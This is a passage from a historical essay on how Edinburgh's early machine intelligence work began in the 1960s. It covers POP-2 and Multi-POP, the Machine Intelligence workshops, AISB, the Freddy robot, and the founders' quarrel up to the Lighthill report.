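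POP-2 was under way before the unit joined the department in October, but Burstall and Popplestone's manual for it and Michie's article on memo functions both came out in 1968. It is easy to credit the original small group with later work because the unit kept its name for some years. The University of Edinburgh's *Images relating to the History of Artificial Intelligence* lists Michie as the unit's head until 1971.

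### Mini-MAC and what replaced it

Michie also wanted a multi-access system, which would let several people use the computer at once from separate terminals and get replies as they worked. He had visited Project MAC, the large time-sharing project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and came back very impressed. With Collins, he planned a small version called Mini-MAC. Popplestone thought it was for four users. The computer would give each person a turn, then copy that person's whole program to a small magnetic disc and load the next person's.

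Elliott never got the discs to work. Popplestone proposed spending the disc money on more main memory and keeping everyone's programs there together, all written in POP-2. The resulting system, Multi-POP, gave each user a short slot of time and checked whether the slot had run out whenever a program entered a procedure or jumped back to repeat something. Some of its software for handling terminals came from the abandoned design, and a 1967 guide to Multi-POP appeared as a Mini-MAC report, so the old name also covered the new system.

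Because users shared one memory, everyone had to wait while the garbage collector ran, and users booked a quota of memory in advance. The staff called going over the quota "joyriding", and the operator could kill a joyrider's program if the machine was running poorly. Popplestone gives most of the credit for making Multi-POP reliable to Ray Dunn, who rewrote Popplestone's prototype until none of the original code was left.

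The system stayed in use until the mid-1970s. Pat Ambler and Burstall wrote a question-answering program in POP-2. Burstall and John Darlington used Multi-POP for their first work on automatically transforming programs into better ones, and Robert Boyer and J Strother Moore used it to prove facts about programs. Williams and colleagues credit POP-2 with supporting much of the later AI research and teaching in Britain.

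## How did the unit become a university department in 1966?

In September 1965, eight months after the university recognised the unit, Michie held the first Machine Intelligence Workshop in Edinburgh. The workshop became annual, and its papers became a book series. According to Imperial College London's *Machine Intelligence series*, Michie was editor-in-chief of the first 17 volumes, and Muggleton took over in July 2000.

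The first volume came out in 1967. Doran and Michie wrote about the Graph Traverser, Schofield about the eight-puzzle and Popplestone about proving theorems by computer. Outsiders contributed too. Ted Elcock and A. M. Murray of Aberdeen University described a program that learned to play Go-Moku, a board game in which players try to get five stones in a row. Max Clowes wrote about getting computers to interpret pictures.

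The second workshop took place in September 1966, a month before the unit joined the new department. The contents list in the Centre for Computing History's *Machine Intelligence Volume 2* includes a paper by Michie and Chambers on BOXES, a program that took the reinforcement learning method MENACE had used for a board game and applied it to balancing a pole on a moving cart. A cart and pole can be in infinitely many positions, so each box covered a range of them. For each box, the program chose whether to push the cart left or right based on how long the pole had stayed up after each choice in the past.

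By the fourth volume, in 1969, the series had a section on designing intelligent robots. Imperial College London's *Machine Intelligence Volume 4* shows that one of its papers was by Patrick Hayes and John McCarthy, who had named artificial intelligence and now worked at Stanford. Leading Americans were now visiting Michie's unit, which must have helped when he asked for money.

### AISB and the Metamathematics Unit

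Others besides Michie were organising the field. In September 1964, a year before Michie's workshop, researchers met in London for a one-day symposium on "Artificial Intelligence and Simulation of Behaviour". Alonso (2024), in *The Early Days of the AISB*, thinks Robin Milner, later a leading computer scientist, most likely arranged it. In October Clowes asked the British Computer Society to support a study group of the same name, and the society agreed in November. The group became known as AISB.

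AISB's steering committee had five members: Michie, his wartime colleague Good, the psychologist Donald Broadbent, the computer scientist Christopher Strachey, and Clowes, who served as secretary and "dogsbody". The British Computer Society contributed £10, and the subscription was ten shillings. Burstall and Doran took over the newsletter in April 1966, so the unit was soon doing much of the group's work. That November, Burstall complained that the parent society had been charging five to seven guineas for admission to symposia, more than ten times AISB's subscription. Strachey favoured cutting the connection altogether.

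AISB let British researchers meet, but it could not employ them. Meltzer's Metamathematics Unit at Edinburgh provided jobs for a second group, separate from Michie's, which worked on getting computers to prove theorems. In one common method, the program assumes that the statement to be proved is false and looks for a contradiction. Suppose the program is told that it is raining, and that either it is not raining or the street is wet. To prove that the street is wet, the program assumes that the street is not wet. Together with the second fact, this implies that it is not raining, which contradicts the first fact, so the street must be wet.

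As facts are added, the number of possible combinations grows very quickly, and most of them lead nowhere. The Graph Traverser had much the same difficulty with its puzzles. In 1971 Robert Kowalski and Donald Kuehner of Meltzer's group published a method in which each step builds on the result of the last, and a rule selects which part of that result to work on. Williams and colleagues note that a restricted version became the basis of the programming language Prolog.

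Meltzer stayed out of the 1966 department, and his unit joined the other AI groups only in 1970. That year he also became the founding editor of the journal *Artificial Intelligence*.

### The recruits from Cambridge

Richard Gregory, a psychologist who studied perception, had his own laboratory at Cambridge. He was growing bored with research on the retina because he wanted to know what went on further inside the head. Christopher Longuet-Higgins, a fellow of the same college, was a professor of theoretical chemistry. *Brain boxes* (Bushell, 2025) describes how Longuet-Higgins became interested in the 1960s in how the brain stores and retrieves information, and came to see computers as a tool for studying it. The two men wanted to set up a brain research institute.

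Michie usually gets the credit for drawing them away from a plan to build the institute at Sussex. Howe writes that Michie persuaded them to join forces with him while they were still planning it. Gregory gave a slightly different account in 2006 to Web of Stories, an archive of filmed interviews. He said that Cambridge turned the institute down because it was already starting two new subjects. They then tried Brighton, where the University of Sussex is, but that "didn't work for various reasons". Eventually Swann, by then Edinburgh's principal, set them up in Scotland.

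Gregory was speaking forty years later, but he had no obvious reason to invent two failures. The versions are also compatible. Michie had a working group and enthusiasm for the subject, and Swann could offer posts and buildings. Both men would have been more persuasive if the alternatives had already failed.

The university created the Department of Machine Intelligence and Perception in October 1966, but Gregory and Longuet-Higgins did not move to Edinburgh until 1967. The university lists them as heads of their sections only from that year. For its first few months, then, the department consisted largely of Michie's unit. Once the two men arrived, it had three parts: the Experimental Programming Unit, Gregory's Bionics Research Laboratory and Longuet-Higgins's Theoretical Section.

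The university had trouble finding somewhere to put the group. By Gregory's account, which he had probably given many times, the Church of Scotland offered a large deconsecrated church but withdrew it on hearing of the plan to build a robot, because it could not accept the idea of a robot walking up the aisle. Swann gave them an army building instead and said he could have the soldiers out in six months. Gregory claimed in 2006 that the soldiers were still there.

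### Who paid for the department?

The university's web pages give different sources for the department's funding. Williams names a large SRC grant held jointly by Michie, Gregory and Longuet-Higgins, while another page lists the Nuffield Foundation, a charitable trust. Both may be right, since Bushell writes that the SRC grant helped to fund the department, which would allow for another funder.

There is more evidence for the SRC's part, since Howe also names it as the main sponsor of the school that replaced the department in 1970. It is unclear what the Nuffield Foundation paid for, if it did contribute.

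A third body, the Royal Society, came in through salaries. The University of Edinburgh's *Hugh Christopher Longuet-Higgins* records that Longuet-Higgins gave up his Cambridge position for an SRC senior research fellowship, and a year later became a Royal Society Research Professor. He held that professorship until he retired in 1988. It gave him an independence that Michie did not have, because it did not depend on the success of the robot or on the SRC's continued interest in AI.

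Gregory remembered "lots and lots of money" and sixty academics. Sixty seems high for university posts alone, so he may have been counting researchers on grants and perhaps students.

### The robot and the quarrel

The founders' common project was a robot that could see and handle objects. Gregory wanted to use it to try out his ideas about perception, and Michie wanted to use it to bring the unit's work on problem solving and learning together in one system. Everyone called the robot Freddy. Its full name, according to Williams, was FREDERICK, an acronym describing a friendly robot that would teach, converse, entertain and look things up.

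Michie (1990), in *Lighthill 17 years on*, credited Gregory with much of the thinking behind it. Gregory held that the most efficient place to store information about the world is the world itself. A robot that needs to know where a cup is can look, so it doesn't need a complete, up-to-date record of the room. He also held that perception depends on internal models, so a person who sees the front of a cup assumes it has a back. The robot would therefore need some knowledge of cups to interpret its camera images. Michie and his co-workers had acknowledged both ideas in a 1971 paper, before he had Lighthill's criticisms to answer.

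Howe divides the founders differently, saying that Michie was mainly interested in design principles for intelligent robots, whereas Gregory and Longuet-Higgins wanted computer models that would help explain how the mind works. This is fair to Longuet-Higgins but slightly oversimplifies Gregory's aims, since he wanted both to explain the mind and to build a robot. Howe himself and the engineer Stephen Salter, both colleagues of Gregory's from Cambridge, also made contributions to Freddy that Michie called crucial.

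Michie's view was also broader than robot building. In *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, Michie (1973) described the scientific goal of AI as a systematic theory of intelligent processes "wherever they may be found", and he considered the word "artificial" rather unfortunate for that reason. Longuet-Higgins could have agreed with that goal, but the two disagreed about how to pursue it. Michie thought the way to such a theory was to build a complete system, which required a large team. Freddy needed a vision system, machinery and a programming environment to control them, and Williams and colleagues list nine people who worked on it.

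Longuet-Higgins preferred small projects aimed at one mental ability at a time. His group worked on music, English grammar and meaning, and a typewriter with rudimentary text prediction. In 1969, he, David Willshaw and Peter Buneman published a model of memory called the associative net. The net is like a grid of input wires crossing output wires, with a switch at every crossing. To store a pair of patterns, it turns on each switch where an active input wire meets an active output wire. If inputs 1 and 3 go with outputs B and D, it turns on four switches. When inputs 1 and 3 are active again, B and D each receive two signals, enough to make them fire, and so the net recalls the output pattern. The same grid can hold many pairs, although mistakes appear as it fills up.

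This was a theory of how a brain might store memories, and three people could work it out without a robot. To Longuet-Higgins, Freddy must have looked like an expensive way to learn very little about people. Michie could answer that modelling one ability in isolation avoids the hard problem of getting several abilities to work together. Both were reasonable ways to do research, but they made very different demands on the same department's staff, money and computer.

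Bushell gives more weight to practical causes, especially competition for computer time and the question of who would do the administration. These are hard to separate from the argument about aims, since a large robot project needs more computer time and more administration. Personalities also mattered, and Gregory said that Longuet-Higgins and Michie "didn't get on terribly well". He also said that he disliked running the department, never learned to program properly and missed Cambridge. He thought they had started too early, with inadequate computers.

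### What happened next

Gregory left for Bristol in 1970. The university considered moving Longuet-Higgins's group out of the department, then turned the whole department into a School of Artificial Intelligence under a steering committee. Howe took over Gregory's laboratory, Michie's unit became the Department of Machine Intelligence, and Meltzer's became the Department of Computational Logic. The robot work continued. National Museums Scotland describes the first Freddy as a prototype with a mounted camera that stood on a circular platform and pushed the platform around beneath it instead of moving across the floor. By 1973 its successor, Freddy II, could find the parts of a wooden toy in a heap and assemble them.

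The quarrel continued in the new school, and the SRC knew about it. Howe presents Lighthill's review as the council's response, but Michie objected that the council never commissioned it. By his account, Flowers, the council's chairman, personally asked Lighthill for the review after reading a draft of an official review that had marked machine intelligence for more support. Lighthill's report, published in 1973, was scathing about robotics, and Longuet-Higgins sided with him. Michie dated the end of Freddy's funding to February 1973, but Williams and colleagues date Freddy II from 1973 to 1976, so some of the work must have survived. In 1974 the university replaced the school with a single Department of Artificial Intelligence under Meltzer and gave Michie a separate research unit. Longuet-Higgins left for Sussex. By 1979 the new department had four academic staff.

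### Was Edinburgh first?

Some later accounts call the 1966 department the first AI department in the world, and credit Michie with founding British AI almost single-handedly.

Whether Edinburgh had the first AI department depends on what counts as a department. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Stanford had AI groups before October 1966, but these were projects and laboratories, and Edinburgh may well have been the first university to give the subject its own department. Gregory claimed only that they were first in Europe, and spoke of "two American departments that had just got going". Williams and colleagues are also cautious and describe Edinburgh as one of the few centres in the world, along with Stanford, MIT and Carnegie Mellon. The name also complicates the claim, because Edinburgh had no department called "Artificial Intelligence" until 1974.

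The phrase "almost single-handedly" is much harder to defend. AISB had 60 members on 1 May 1965, before the first workshop. Alonso points out that they were not all in Edinburgh, "as one is sometimes led to believe". They included psychologists, staff of the computer makers Elliott Brothers and IBM, and people from the Ministry of Aviation, the Bank of England and the BBC. Paying ten shillings to join a society doesn't prove that someone was doing research, and some members were probably just curious. But the list shows that Michie was organising a field that already interested many other people.

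Aberdeen is better evidence, because researchers there were writing programs. Besides the Go-Moku player, Elcock and J. M. Foster developed Absys, a language in which the programmer stated what had to be true of the answer and the system worked out how to satisfy those statements. It anticipated some of what Prolog later did. The Aberdeen group was smaller than Edinburgh's and never had as much money, which may be why popular histories often leave it out.

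British work on intelligent machines was also older than either group. In the late 1940s the neurophysiologist Grey Walter built small wheeled robots in Bristol that steered towards light and found their way round obstacles, and the psychiatrist Ross Ashby built a machine that rearranged its own connections until it became stable. Both men worked in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, and mostly used special-purpose electronics. AI came to mean programs for digital computers, which arguably excludes their machines, but Strachey, who sat on AISB's committee, had also preceded Michie in programming computers. He had a program playing draughts on a computer at Manchester by 1952, when Michie was still finishing his doctorate on mice.
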